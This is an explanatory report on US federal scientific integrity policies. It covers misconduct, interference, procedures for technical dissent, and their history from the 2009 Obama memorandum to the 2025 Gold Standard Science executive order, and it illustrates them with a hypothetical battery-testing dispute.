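# Scientific integrity policies and differing professional opinion procedures in US agencies

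## What counts as misconduct, interference or honest disagreement in government science

Scientific integrity policies are internal rules meant to keep the science at US federal agencies honest and free from improper pressure. Differing professional opinion procedures, which are less common, let an employee who disagrees with a technical position put the disagreement in writing and get an answer. The two deal with different kinds of disputes about science inside government.

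Suppose an agency tests a home battery 200 times and it overheats in six of the trials. The published report counts two failures in 196 trials because the team excluded four failures that it attributed to shipping damage. A scientist at the agency thinks the report overstates how safe the battery is. The scientist's options depend on what went wrong, if anything did.

If the team invented the shipping damage, or dropped the four failures without disclosing them, it committed research misconduct. If the team reported six failures and a superior cut the number to two before publication with no technical reason, that is interference. If the report describes the four units openly but the scientist finds the evidence of damage weak, that is technical dissent, which is a disagreement about a finding, a method or a technical judgement. A scientist who accepts the figure of two in 196 but thinks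 the agency should not allow such a battery indoors has a policy disagreement. A scientist who reports that batteries already on sale are likely to start fires, or that the agency broke the law in approving them, is a whistleblower.

These five situations can overlap. A whistleblower, for example, may well be reporting misconduct or interference. But federal rules treat the five very differently, and technical dissent gets the least attention.

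### Research misconduct and the clause on opinion

Agencies take their definition of misconduct from the *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* (2000), issued by the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP is a White House body that Congress created in 1976 to advise the president on science and coordinate science policy across agencies. The policy covers all federally funded research, including research by the agencies' own staff.

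Misconduct is fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. Fabrication is inventing data or results and putting them on record. Falsification is tampering with materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data in a way that makes the research record inaccurate. Plagiarism is using another person's ideas, processes, results or words without credit. To find misconduct, an agency must show that the person departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

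Leaving out the four battery failures is therefore not automatically falsification. When commenters on the draft policy noted that researchers sometimes have good reason to omit data, OSTP replied that an omission counts as falsification when it misleads the reader about the results. A reader who knows about the four units and why they were excluded can include them and redo the calculation.

The definition ends with this sentence: "Research misconduct does not include honest error or differences of opinion." The 1999 draft had "honest differences of opinion", but OSTP cut the second "honest" as redundant. Administrations of both parties have kept the exclusion since. It appears in the 2024 regulation on health research, in President Trump's 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, and in the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), an order that took effect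 in August and repeats it twice.

Excluding honest disagreement from the definition of misconduct protects scientists from penalties that can be heavy. These range from a letter of reprimand to a bar on federal funding, and Commerce Department employees can also be dismissed. Without the exclusion, a manager annoyed by a contrary analysis could call the dissenter's choice of method falsification, and the dissenter could say the same of the report's authors. An accuser must instead point to invention, manipulation, concealment or copying.

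The protection has limits, though, because OSTP did not require the accuser to prove that there was no honest disagreement. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) explains how this works in health research, where that office oversees misconduct cases. An institution must weigh any evidence of honest error, whoever supplies it, and its report on the initial inquiry must note potential evidence of honest error or a difference of opinion. If there is no evidence of honest error and the accused offers none, the institution need not disprove it. The office also recommends checking whether notebooks, raw data and progress reports support the explanation, so a scientist who wrote down the reasons for a judgement at the time is in a much better position than one who reconstructs them later.

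The exclusion for honest disagreement also protects dissenters only from a charge of misconduct. It does not stop a manager from giving one duller work without making that charge.

### Interference

Misconduct rules mainly cover the people who do research, while scientific integrity also covers those who manage it, use it and talk about it. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published the first government-wide definition of scientific integrity in 2023. *A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* defined it as keeping to professional practices, ethical behavior and "the principles of honesty and objectivity" when doing science, managing it, using its results and communicating about it. It also named inclusivity, transparency and protection from inappropriate influence as "hallmarks" of scientific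 integrity.

The same framework defines inappropriate influence as an attempt to shape or interfere in scientific activities, or the communication or use of findings, "against well-accepted scientific methods and theories or without scientific justification". The council's examples include delaying a scientific product for reasons other than technical merit or advance notice, reassigning scientists in order to undermine the science, and misrepresenting uncertainties. Political interference is interference by political officials or for political reasons.

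A footnote adds that differences of scientific opinion "are not necessarily inappropriate influence", so a superior may overrule a team. If the director in the battery case read the shipping records, concluded that the four units had arrived cracked and wrote that down, the case is a technical disagreement between people of unequal rank. If the director changed the number because the manufacturer had complained, it is interference. The difference is whether the director had a scientific reason, and the two cases can look identical to an outsider.

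Agencies have since worded the test differently, and small changes in wording affect which cases qualify. *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's bureau for measurement science and technical standards, drops the "or" from the council's phrase, so that influence must apparently both go against accepted methods and lack scientific justification. This may be a drafting error, but as written it requires a complainant to show more. NIST also broadens political interference to include interference for partisan, ideological or regional advantage. It recognises that political appointees and agency leaders may set research priorities, as long as they do not use that power to suppress findings.

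The Department of Justice narrowed the idea further in a September 2025 policy, under which influence is inappropriate if it is dishonest, misleading or otherwise contrary to department policy. The policy excludes differences of opinion "reached in good faith" and the reasonable resolution of conflicts between scientific findings. Under that wording, a director who overruled the battery team sincerely but for weak reasons would probably not have exerted inappropriate influence.

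The Department of Commerce's 2026 order, by contrast, does not define inappropriate influence or political interference. Its definition of scientific integrity adds transparency to the principles and peer review to the activities, but has no sentence on hallmarks. An employee who alleges interference under the order has to argue from its general words about honesty and objectivity or rely on a bureau's own policy, which is allowed if it does not conflict with the order.

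### Honest disagreement has no procedure of its own

A scientist who thinks the battery team made a poor call, but doesn't allege misconduct or interference, has very little recourse, because the complaint procedures start from an allegation against somebody. Under the Commerce order, the complaint should name each person accused, and a departmental committee that investigates it must recommend one of three findings: no violation, honest error, or a violation. A finding of honest error brings advice on correcting the record. But if the committee decides that setting the four units aside was defensible and that the dissenting scientist still has the better argument, none of the three findings fits. The committee would dismiss the allegation, and the report would stand as published.

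OSTP excluded differences of opinion from the misconduct process, the one process that every research agency had to have. An agency that wants dissent reviewed and answered must therefore create a separate process.

The National Science and Technology Council included whether scientists "may express differing scientific opinions" among the features the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would use to assess agency policies. It cited guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency, the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as examples. The NRC, the independent agency that licenses and regulates civilian nuclear power, has a differing professional opinion program that lets staff contest an established agency position in writing.

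Agencies can permit disagreement much more easily than they can set up a procedure for it. Under the 2025 White House order, their updated policies should "provide for consideration of different or dissenting viewpoints", but each agency decides how. In response, the Department of Justice committed its staff to using "appropriate and transparent mechanisms" for expressing differing scientific opinions, but its policy does not describe one. The Commerce order includes neither that commitment nor a mechanism. A scientist who is allowed to disagree can email an objection, but without a procedure cannot expect a named official to read it, answer it and file it.

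### Objections to policy, and reports of danger

Scientific integrity rules mostly do not cover policy disagreements. The White House order applies to science that informs agency decisions and expressly excludes the non-scientific aspects of those decisions. NIST scientists may discuss their findings with the press and public in their official roles, but they need prior approval for any official statement that a reader could take as a judgement on federal policy. Under such a rule, the battery scientist could say that six units in 200 overheated but would need clearance to add that the product should come off the market. The scientist could give that opinion in a personal capacity, subject to ethics rules and without claiming to represent the agency.

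That works well enough while everyone agrees where the science stops, but a recent dispute at the Commerce Department shows that they may not. In June 2026 the department issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, an order on the techniques that keep published statistics from revealing facts about individuals. According to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)*, a critical account from an association of data users, the order limits the methods available to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis and will result in less privacy, less usable data, or both. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) takes no position on whether the order should stand and describes the debate as centered on the distinction between policy and statistics.

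A Census Bureau statistician who argues that the permitted methods leave people identifiable is making a technical claim, while one who argues that the public should accept coarser tables in return for more privacy is making a policy claim. Many real objections would contain both. A department that chooses a method by policy order may also treat every later objection to the method as an objection to policy.

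Whistleblowing has a firmer boundary, because Congress drew it. The law protects an employee who discloses information that he or she reasonably believes is evidence of one of the following:

- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety
- a breach of a law, rule or regulation
- abuse of authority
- gross mismanagement, or gross waste of public money

A scientist's belief that colleagues should have counted four more failures is not, by itself, any of these. It could become a disclosure of danger if the scientist can tie the uncounted failures to a definite risk of fire in people's homes. In much technical dissent, the scientist thinks the number is wrong but cannot say that anyone will be hurt.

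### Which rules outrank which

These definitions sit in documents of very different strength.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | Can a new president undo it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | No |
| Executive order | President | White House order on Gold Standard Science, 2025 | Yes, at once |
| Presidential memorandum | President | Memorandum on scientific integrity, January 2021 | Yes, at once |
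| OSTP guidance | OSTP | Guidance on Gold Standard Science, June 2025 | In effect yes, by telling OSTP to replace it |
| Department order | Secretary of the department | Department of Commerce order on scientific integrity, 2026 | Indirectly, by instructing the secretary |
| Bureau directive | Bureau | NIST order on scientific integrity, 2024 | Indirectly, through the department |

The most important difference is between the top row and the rest. The Congressional Research Service, in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, explained that a president cannot repeal or amend a statute alone but can immediately revoke a predecessor's executive orders. The power to issue executive orders rests on accepted practice. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, notes that the Constitution does not mention them and that no statute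 gives presidents a general power to issue them.

An executive order is more formal than a presidential memorandum, but the Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concluded that the two have the same legal effect, which depends on the substance of a president's action rather than its title. Both remain in force after a change of administration until a president changes or revokes them, unless the document provides otherwise. Agency regulations, such as the misconduct rule for health research, rank just below statutes. A president cannot cancel one simply by signing an order, because the agency ordinarily has to propose the change and take public comment first.

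Agencies use different names for their internal policies. The Commerce Department sets continuing policy for all its bureaus through Department Administrative Orders, or DAOs (Department of Commerce, *Department Administrative Orders*). DAOs bind NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The NRC's equivalents are management directives. Although the NRC is an independent commission, the White House can still affect these directives. To comply with an executive order, the NRC removed references to its collective bargaining agreement from the directive that governs all the others (NRC, 2025).

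A president can undo a rule faster by signing an order that revokes it than by instructing agencies to change it. The Commerce Department issued a scientific integrity order on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of president. The White House order of May 2025 required agency heads to re-examine every such policy from the previous four years and to revise or rescind them where necessary. Until agencies had new policies, they were to follow those of January 19, 2021, except where these conflicted with the White House order. Commerce's replacement took effect on August 19, 2026, almost fifteen months after the White House order, and the department lists a separate new order on Gold Standard Science under the same date.

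A dissent procedure that exists only in a department order or a bureau directive is exposed to the same treatment. Employees probably also have little standing to defend it, judging by the rules above it. The White House order of 2025 and the Justice Department's policy both state that they create no right anyone can enforce against the government in court.

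## The presidential memoranda of 2009 and 2021 and the 2023 framework

Nearly everything that federal agencies have written on scientific integrity derives from two presidential memoranda, which Barack Obama signed in 2009 and Joe Biden in 2021, and from the guidance that OSTP and interagency groups wrote to implement them. Obama's memorandum addressed interference and did not mention technical dissent, while Biden's required agencies to have a procedure for scientific disagreements. The guidance of 2022 and 2023 outlined such a procedure, but agencies had considerable freedom not to follow it.

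The White House set deadlines at almost every stage and missed most of those it had set for itself.

| Instrument | Who had to act | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum, March 9, 2009 | OSTP director, to recommend presidential action | 120 days, so July 2009 | OSTP issued guidance on December 17, 2010 |
| OSTP memorandum, December 17, 2010 | Agencies, to report what they had done | 120 days, so April 2011 | 30 replied, six of them with draft or finished policies |
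| Presidential memorandum, January 27, 2021 | A task force, to review agency policies | 120 days after its members' appointment | It started in May 2021 and reported in January 2022 |
| The same | The task force, to write a framework for assessing policies | 120 days after the review, so May 2022 | The framework came out in January 2023 |
| The same | Agencies, to send OSTP new or updated policies | 180 days after the report, so July 2022 | The deadline fell six months before the model policy appeared |
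| Model policy, January 2023 | Scientific integrity officers, to post procedures, including one for differing opinions | One year after the agency's own policy | This bound only agencies that adopted the clause |

### Obama's memorandum and OSTP's late reply

Under President George W. Bush, federal scientists complained that officials were censoring their work, especially on climate change. Congress responded in 2007 with the America COMPETES Act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, later explained that the act required OSTP to develop principles for the open exchange of data and results from federal research. This requirement is the closest these policies come to a basis in statute, but it covers only how results are communicated and does not address how to settle disagreements about them.

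The controversy outlasted the act. A bulletin for the American Institute of Physics by Jones, *Obama Calls for Scientific Integrity*, presented the 2009 memorandum as a response to years of dispute under the previous administration. In it, Obama (2009), in *Memorandum on Scientific Integrity*, wrote that political officials "should not suppress or alter scientific or technological findings and conclusions". He asked the director of OSTP to recommend further action based on six principles:

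- Agencies should choose scientists for their knowledge, credentials, experience and integrity.
- They should have rules that protect the scientific process.
- Science used in policy should go through established checks, including peer review where appropriate.
- Agencies should publish the findings they rely on, unless the law restricts them.
- They should have procedures for cases in which someone may have compromised the science.
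- They should adopt whatever further procedures are necessary, including whistleblower protections.

The fifth of the six principles in Obama's 2009 memorandum is the origin of today's complaint procedures. None of the six addresses good-faith disagreement between scientists. Obama set no deadline for the agencies themselves, which only had to supply OSTP with information and coordinate any interim procedures with it.

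Agencies waited 21 months before John Holdren, the OSTP director, asked them for policies in four areas: the foundations of scientific integrity, public communications, advisory committees, and the professional development of government scientists. The communications section of Holdren's memorandum is the most concrete. Federal scientists may speak to the media about their official work after coordinating with their supervisor and the public affairs office, and public affairs officers may never ask or direct them to alter findings. Agencies also need a mechanism for resolving disputes about whether an interview or other public communication should go ahead, but the memorandum doesn't require one for disagreements among scientists about how to interpret data.

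*White House scientific integrity guidelines* (2010), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, called the memorandum 17 months late and "almost contentless", and found little in it that the president had not already said. The criticism of its content is fair for the opening part, which mostly restates his principles, but less fair for the rule on public affairs officers, which gave scientists something definite to cite.

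Holdren let each agency choose its own mechanisms. The White House's *Agencies Report Scientific Integrity Progress* lists first replies from 30 departments, agencies and offices, including every executive department, but only six sent even a draft policy. In a later round, 20 federal bodies submitted final or nearly final policies, according to the White House's *Scientific Integrity Policies Increasingly in Place*.

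### The cases behind the second memorandum

Biden signed his memorandum a week after taking office, and the Federal Register published it as *Restoring Trust in Government Through Scientific Integrity and Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021). It required agencies to review web pages, reports and data issued since January 20, 2017, the day of President Trump's first inauguration, and to update any that were inconsistent with the memorandum's principles.

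*Protecting the Integrity of Government Science* (2022), the National Science and Technology Council report by the task force that Biden set up, describes two of the best-known cases. Both arose in the Department of Commerce.

In 2019, during Hurricane Dorian, President Trump gave out forecast information that contradicted the National Weather Service. Political leaders at the White House and the Commerce Department did not correct him and instead directed political officials at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, to issue a press release purporting to correct the forecasters, whom nobody had consulted. The National Academy of Public Administration investigated for NOAA and found violations of the agency's scientific integrity policy. The Commerce Department's inspector general found "significant flaws" in the drafting of the release,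 in which lawyers with no expertise in meteorology had played leading roles. Nobody was penalized, and the officials who could have imposed a penalty had given the instructions themselves.

The second case was the 2020 census. The Census Bureau advised against asking about citizenship because the question would almost certainly lower the response rate. The Secretary of Commerce decided to include it anyway, and the Supreme Court rejected his reasoning as "contrived". Later the bureau asked for more time to finish the count during the pandemic, then announced that it would speed up instead. The inspector general found that the bureau had not made the decision to speed up.

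The census question is the less clear-cut of the two, because a secretary may accept a lower response rate to pursue another goal. The Supreme Court objected to the reason the secretary gave. The problem is not limited to one party. *Federal Scientific Integrity Policies*, a Congressional Research Service primer for Congress, cites a 2013 ruling in which a federal judge called a decision by Obama's health secretary politically motivated and scientifically unjustified.

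Both Commerce cases were conflicts between scientists and the superiors who overrode or bypassed them, not disagreements among scientists. Biden designed most of his memorandum to prevent such interference. It extended scientific integrity policies to agencies that only use science, to political appointees, and to contractors who do scientific work. Every agency had to name a senior career employee, whom this report calls the scientific integrity officer, to oversee its policy. Agencies that fund, conduct or oversee research also had to have a chief science officer within 120 days.

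Biden's 2021 memorandum, published in the Federal Register, covered disagreement among scientists in half a sentence. He required agency heads to publish procedures, "as appropriate", for reporting, investigating and appealing alleged breaches, and "for resolving any disputes or disagreements about scientific methods and conclusions". He did not specify who should resolve disagreements, how, or how quickly. Agencies also had to publish the number of investigations and appeals each year, but this count covered alleged breaches, not disagreements.

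### What the 2022 report advised on dissent

The task force had 57 members from 29 agencies and began work in May 2021, according to the White House's *Scientific Integrity Task Force*. It received comments from more than 200 individuals and organizations, held four roundtables with over 175 participants from across the government, and drew more than 650 people to three public listening sessions. When it compared existing policies, it found that some included specific mechanisms for differing scientific opinions and others did not address them.

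In a foreword, OSTP's leaders added dissent to the principles of scientific integrity, writing that scientists should be free to voice "legitimate disagreement". The body of the National Science and Technology Council report went a little further and stated that agencies need "clear and transparent processes" for handling disagreements. It then offered four practices, all of them for agencies "to consider":

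- **Work up in stages.** Start with longer discussion in the research team and bring in outside technical expertise if that fails. Limit the discussion to people with relevant expertise.
- **Use an independent external review** when ordinary peer review cannot settle the matter, and tell the reviewers exactly which points are in dispute.
- **Write down what remains unresolved**, and make sure that the differing opinion travels from the first scientific document to the final decision.
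- **Have leaders back dissent in public**, by stating often that differing opinions and uncertainty are a legitimate part of scientific advice.

The third practice matters most for someone who wants a disagreement recorded. It would give the scientist in the battery example a paragraph in the papers that reach the decision maker, even if everyone else on the project thought shipping damage had caused the four excluded failures.

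The task force had little evidence that the practices it selected work. It acknowledged that it lacked the time to evaluate each one fully, and it relied on expert opinion and the experience of agencies that used them. Its main example was the Environmental Protection Agency's staged approach, which it described as successful "many times" without giving a number.

The report also advised agencies to make sure that a debate reflects a real difference of scientific opinion and not a wish to reach a predetermined result. This is reasonable, since a company's allies inside an agency could stall a decision by disputing every number. But a manager could use the same test to dismiss an inconvenient objection, and the report does not explain who should apply it.

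### The model policy of 2023

The January 2023 framework turned the report's advice into a model policy that agencies could copy. It also contained the government-wide definition of scientific integrity, a list of features that OSTP would look for in each agency's policy, and measures of progress. OSTP (2023) said that developing the framework involved 30 agencies and feedback from over 1,000 individuals and organizations. The National Science and Technology Council set up a permanent subcommittee of scientific integrity officers to help OSTP assess agencies every two years.

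The model policy's clause on differing scientific opinions works like this:

1. The scientific integrity officer, with input from other scientific officials, develops a transparent mechanism through which employees, contractors and others under the policy can express a differing opinion.
2. An employee who is "substantively engaged" in the science behind a policy decision, and who disagrees with the data, interpretations or conclusions, is encouraged to say so in writing and give reasons.
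3. If internal discussion does not settle the matter, the agency can include it in the questions it puts to peer reviewers, with public results.
4. If there is no peer review, the agency presents the opinion in its deliberative documents so that the decision maker can consider it.

This goes further than any earlier White House document, but a determined manager could get around it. The fourth step is required ("will be represented"), but the third is optional ("can be part of"). An agency can hold a peer review, leave the disagreement out of the reviewers' questions, and still comply with the clause, so nobody outside the original discussion has to see the opinion.

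The model policy's clause on dissent also doesn't require anyone to answer the dissenter. It sets no deadline, names no official to make a decision, and provides for no written reply or appeal. For alleged breaches, by contrast, the policy requires an initial assessment, fact-finding, a determination, an appeal, follow-up on remedies, and reporting.

The second step is also narrow, because it covers only people working on science that informs a policy decision. The encouragement to write would not clearly apply if the battery report was a measurement exercise that informed no policy decision, or if the scientist who objected worked on something else. The general mechanism in the first step might still apply.

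Another limitation is that the administrative record, the file that supports a final decision, may omit the differing opinion. The framework's glossary defines this record as a set of "non-deliberative documents", so an opinion that appears only in deliberative documents would fall outside it. The decision maker would see the objection, but someone who later relied on the record to understand the decision might not.

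The model policy bars supervisors from intimidating or coercing scientists into altering data, findings or professional opinions. It explicitly protects people who report breaches in good faith, but people who file differing opinions have to rely on a general requirement that scientists be able to work free from reprisal.

Agencies were expected and strongly encouraged to have such a procedure, but an agency without one risked very little. The documents differed on whether a procedure was required. Biden's memorandum required it "as appropriate". The model policy used "shall" and allowed one year, but agencies could adopt the model in whole or in part. OSTP would check only whether a policy permitted disagreement, so an agency could have passed with a single sentence. The framework suggested that agencies survey staff on their use of differing opinion processes, but did not include this among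 the critical measures that OSTP would use in its assessments.

### How well agencies complied

The best independent check, GAO's *Scientific Integrity Policies* (2019), predates Biden's memorandum. GAO examined nine agencies that do research, at the request of the senior minority member of the Senate Commerce Committee, and found that all nine had policies based on the federal principles. It also looked at what they had done to educate staff, provide oversight, and monitor and evaluate their work, and made 10 recommendations to six of them.

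GAO found that seven of the nine agencies had taken some action to tell staff about the policy, the exceptions being the Energy Department's Office of Fossil Energy and NIST. GAO testified to Congress that July that seven agencies, including NIST, had broadly similar procedures for handling alleged violations. Federal Times' *Are agencies doing enough to ensure integrity in science* (2019) reported that the Energy Department and NASA had no written procedures. Evaluation was the weakest area, and according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, most of the agencies had taken no steps to evaluate and monitor how they were carrying out their policies.

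GAO's review covers what agencies set up, but the evidence on what happened to complaints comes mostly from advocates. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, analyzed agency records and concluded that very few scientists file complaints and that agencies investigate almost none. In a statement reprinted in SEJ's *Scientific Integrity Policies Now Dead Letters* (2019), PEER reported that the Interior Department had not sustained a complaint since 2015.

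An agency may have few complaints because there is no interference or because its staff think complaining is pointless. In 2022 the National Science and Technology Council judged federal science "fundamentally sound" and said reported violations were few for an enterprise of its size, but it acknowledged that staff underreport concerns or deal with them informally. Consistent with this, Environmental Protection Agency staff made more than 10 requests a year on average for advice on scientific integrity, and in some years as many as 60 to 90. The council's task force also cited an analysis by Emily Berman and Jacob Carter (2018), going back to the 1950s, which found that political interference had become broader and more frequent.

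Outside critics doubted that the task force could judge the policies fairly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Things to Know About the Recent Scientific Integrity Report* (2022) welcomed much of the report but called the agencies' self-reviews insufficient, because the officials on the task force were responsible for carrying out the policies. The task force's report presents this as a strength, noting that many members had developed their own agencies' policies and knew firsthand where those policies had failed. Both points are true, since officials who carry out a policy know its faults but are badly placed to conclude that it does not work.

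Surveys of scientists would help settle the question, because they can reach people who never complained. The National Science and Technology Council planned for such surveys in 2023. Its critical measures included the share of staff who agreed that they could have open discussion without fear of repercussions, and the share who believed their agency would address reported concerns. OSTP and the new subcommittee were to develop these questions and oversee their use across agencies, which would have allowed comparisons between them.

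### Rules that rest on the president

All of these instruments depended on presidential support, and the 2025 executive order on Gold Standard Science largely replaced them. Scientists also could not enforce them in court. Obama included a disclaimer to that effect, and Holdren repeated it.

The National Science and Technology Council found violations by senior officials the hardest to deal with, because those officials are often in the management chain above the scientific integrity officer. In 2023 it responded by letting the new subcommittee take up allegations against senior officials, political appointees and scientific integrity officers. But the subcommittee could only advise or comment, so it could not have penalized anyone over the Dorian press release.

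According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts were concerned that agency policies varied too much in scope and detail, and recommended a law with clear standards and a means of enforcement. The main proposal is the Scientific Integrity Act, which Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, introduced in 2019 and again in 2021. It would legally require agencies that fund, conduct or oversee research to have scientific integrity policies. The House science committee approved it in October 2019, three months after hearing GAO's testimony, but Congress has not enacted it.

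One serious argument against legislating is that agencies differ too much for a single rule. The National Institutes of Health mostly funds other people's research and faces little interference in policymaking, the Food and Drug Administration regulates products worth billions, and the State Department mainly uses science that others produce. The National Science and Technology Council warned that a "one-size-fits-all approach" would not suit them. The council was arguing for tailored policies, not against a statute, but its warning applies to any law detailed enough to enforce.

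Another argument against legal penalties for interference is that, as the task force admitted, interference is often hard to tell from correction without a close look. Careful supervisors might stop making corrections for fear of being penalized. Courts would also have to decide whether an edit had a scientific reason, which they are not well equipped to do. And voters elect presidents partly to direct the agencies, so a law that shields scientists from political officials could also shield them from legitimate supervision.

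These objections apply most strongly to a law that tries to define interference in detail. They are much weaker against a law that only requires each agency to have a procedure, because the agency would still decide its content and the law would only stop a president from abolishing it unilaterally. Still, such a law would not have changed the outcome of the Dorian case. NOAA already had a policy, and an outside panel found that officials had violated it, but nobody outside the chain of command had the power to act on the finding.

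## The 2025 executive order on Gold Standard Science

President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on May 23, 2025. It sets nine standards for federal science, adds rules on data and uncertainty, and reverses much of what agencies had done under Biden's memorandum. It also puts a political appointee in each agency in charge of handling alleged violations. Critics object mainly to who applies the nine standards. They mostly accept the standards themselves as a description of good science, though some find them vague.

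### The case for the order

The White House order begins by claiming that the public has lost confidence in scientists over the past five years, that most researchers believe science faces a reproducibility crisis (too many published results fail when others repeat the work), and that leading researchers have falsified data. The claim about confidence is only partly right. *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, cites Pew research showing that trust was lower than before the pandemic but had recently risen.

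The order then gives examples of agencies misusing science:

- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued guidance on reopening schools that included edits from a teachers' union.
- The National Marine Fisheries Service relied on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale that it thought was "very likely" wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the resulting opinion.
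- Agencies used a climate scenario that assumes more coal use by the end of the century than estimates of recoverable reserves allow.

The whale and climate examples are about cautious assumptions in regulation, and the school example is about an outside group's influence on official advice. None of them is a failed replication. CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, a statement from a free-market think tank, praises the order for tackling irreproducible research. That description fits several of the nine standards, but the examples point to a second aim of making it harder for agencies to regulate on the basis of worst cases.

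### Nine tenets

The order lists the nine standards in a few words each and left OSTP to explain them. OSTP took 31 days, compared with the 21 months it had needed to answer Obama's memorandum. The guidance that OSTP (2025) sent to agencies on June 23 calls the standards "tenets" and covers each in turn:

| Tenet | What agencies should do, according to OSTP |
|---|---|
| Reproducible | Require clear protocols, adequate samples and full documentation |
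| Transparent | Report methods in detail and release raw data where feasible and lawful |
| Communicative of error and uncertainty | Give measures such as confidence intervals and explain what the findings do not establish |
| Collaborative and interdisciplinary | Bring in experts from other divisions or agencies |
| Skeptical of its findings and assumptions | Fund replication studies and explore alternative explanations |
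| Structured for falsifiability of hypotheses | Favor studies that could prove the hypothesis wrong |
| Subject to unbiased peer review | Choose reviewers for expertise, independence and diversity of viewpoint |
| Accepting of negative results as positive outcomes | Expect researchers to report results that fail to support the hypothesis |
| Without conflicts of interest | Require researchers, reviewers and officials to disclose their interests |

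Several of these would help the scientist who doubts the battery report. OSTP wants research reports to include measures of uncertainty such as sensitivity analyses, which show how a result changes when the assumptions change. A report that followed this advice would give the failure rate as about 1 percent without the four disputed units and 3 percent with them. Readers could then judge the exclusion for themselves, and the scientist might not need to file an objection.

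OSTP also tells agencies to support adversarial collaborations, in which teams with opposing hypotheses design a study together. This is the closest the guidance comes to a method for settling technical dissent, but OSTP does not say who may request such a study or who must agree to it.

Political pressure gets much less attention in the OSTP guidance, which defines science without conflicts of interest as free from "financial, personal, or institutional influences" and does not list political ones. Jules Barbati-Dajches, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the American Institute of Physics that agencies first adopted scientific integrity policies mainly to prevent political influence, and that the guidance did not emphasize this goal.

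Each agency had to send OSTP an implementation plan, and post it online, by August 22, 2025. Annual reports are due every September 1 from 2026. The plan had to cover at least five things:

- how the agency is addressing each tenet
- how it will measure adherence to the tenets
- how it will train staff
- how it will use technology, including AI, to carry out the guidance
- what difficulties it has met

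Nothing on this list requires an agency to count complaints, findings or dissenting opinions. Biden's memorandum had required annual counts of investigations and appeals, so the public now has less information about them.

The reports contain some support for the order's defenders. HHS (2026), the annual report of the Department of Health and Human Services, describes a National Institutes of Health (NIH) program that pays for independent replication of important research. It also lists activities that predate the order, such as a 2024 workshop on publication bias. The department acknowledges that staffing problems, which no set of tenets can fix, have made it hard for several divisions to sustain high-quality scientific work.

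### Data, models and uncertainty

Section 4 of the order sets rules that agency heads and employees had to follow within 30 days, before most agencies could have rewritten their policies. An agency must publish the data and models behind "influential scientific information", meaning information likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The order makes exceptions for legal limits, national security, personal privacy and business secrets. Employees who use science in a decision must document uncertainties and weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance.

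Staff may not withhold a model under the freedom of information exemption for internal deliberations unless the agency head authorizes it in writing after notifying OSTP. This rule covers only models, so an agency could presumably still use the exemption to withhold a scientist's memo explaining why a model is wrong.

In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, Barbati-Dajches (2026) argues that tobacco and fossil fuel companies have long used similar demands for open data to oppose health regulation. If agencies could use only studies with public data, they would have to ignore many that rely on confidential records. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a similar rule in Trump's first term, but a court vacated it. The 2025 order is narrower, because it covers information that the agency holds and does not forbid the use of unpublished data. Barbati-Dajches is also concerned that the order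 creates an expectation on which a later rule could build, and this concern is harder to dismiss.

The order's rule on assumptions is the most likely to cause trouble for dissenters. Employees should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent" to the agency's action, but the order does not define "overly". If an agency were using the battery report to set a safety rule, a manager could argue that counting the four disputed failures is overly precautionary and violates the order, and the scientist could reply that leaving them out violates it by concealing uncertainty.

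The order excludes honest differences of opinion from its definition of misconduct, but this exclusion does not extend to its rules on uncertainty, evidence and assumptions. A technical disagreement that cannot count as misconduct can therefore still lead to an alleged violation of those rules.

### Undoing the 2021 memorandum

By May 2025, Trump had already revoked Biden's memorandum through an earlier order. Section 5 of the new order required agencies to "promptly revoke" any organizational changes, designations and documents they had issued under the memorandum, and to return to the organization they would have had without it. Read literally, this removes any scientific integrity officer an agency appointed because of the memorandum, but not one who held the post under an older policy.

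In the meantime, the policies in effect on January 19, 2021, came back into force. Some of them predate Trump's first administration, although the order describes them as that administration's policies. STM's *Agencies start to release ‘Gold Standard Science’ approaches*, a newsletter from a publishers' association, reports that the EPA reinstated its 2012 policy. Agencies with Obama-era policies therefore kept any protections against interference in those policies and mostly lost the later additions.

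Barbati-Dajches compared current agency web pages with archived copies to see what the agencies had removed. In January 2025, the policies at NOAA, NIST and the National Science Foundation all described scientific integrity officers. The reverted policies at NOAA and NIST are vague about who oversees enforcement, and the National Science Foundation's does not mention such a person. None of the three explains in detail what happens after someone reports a violation.

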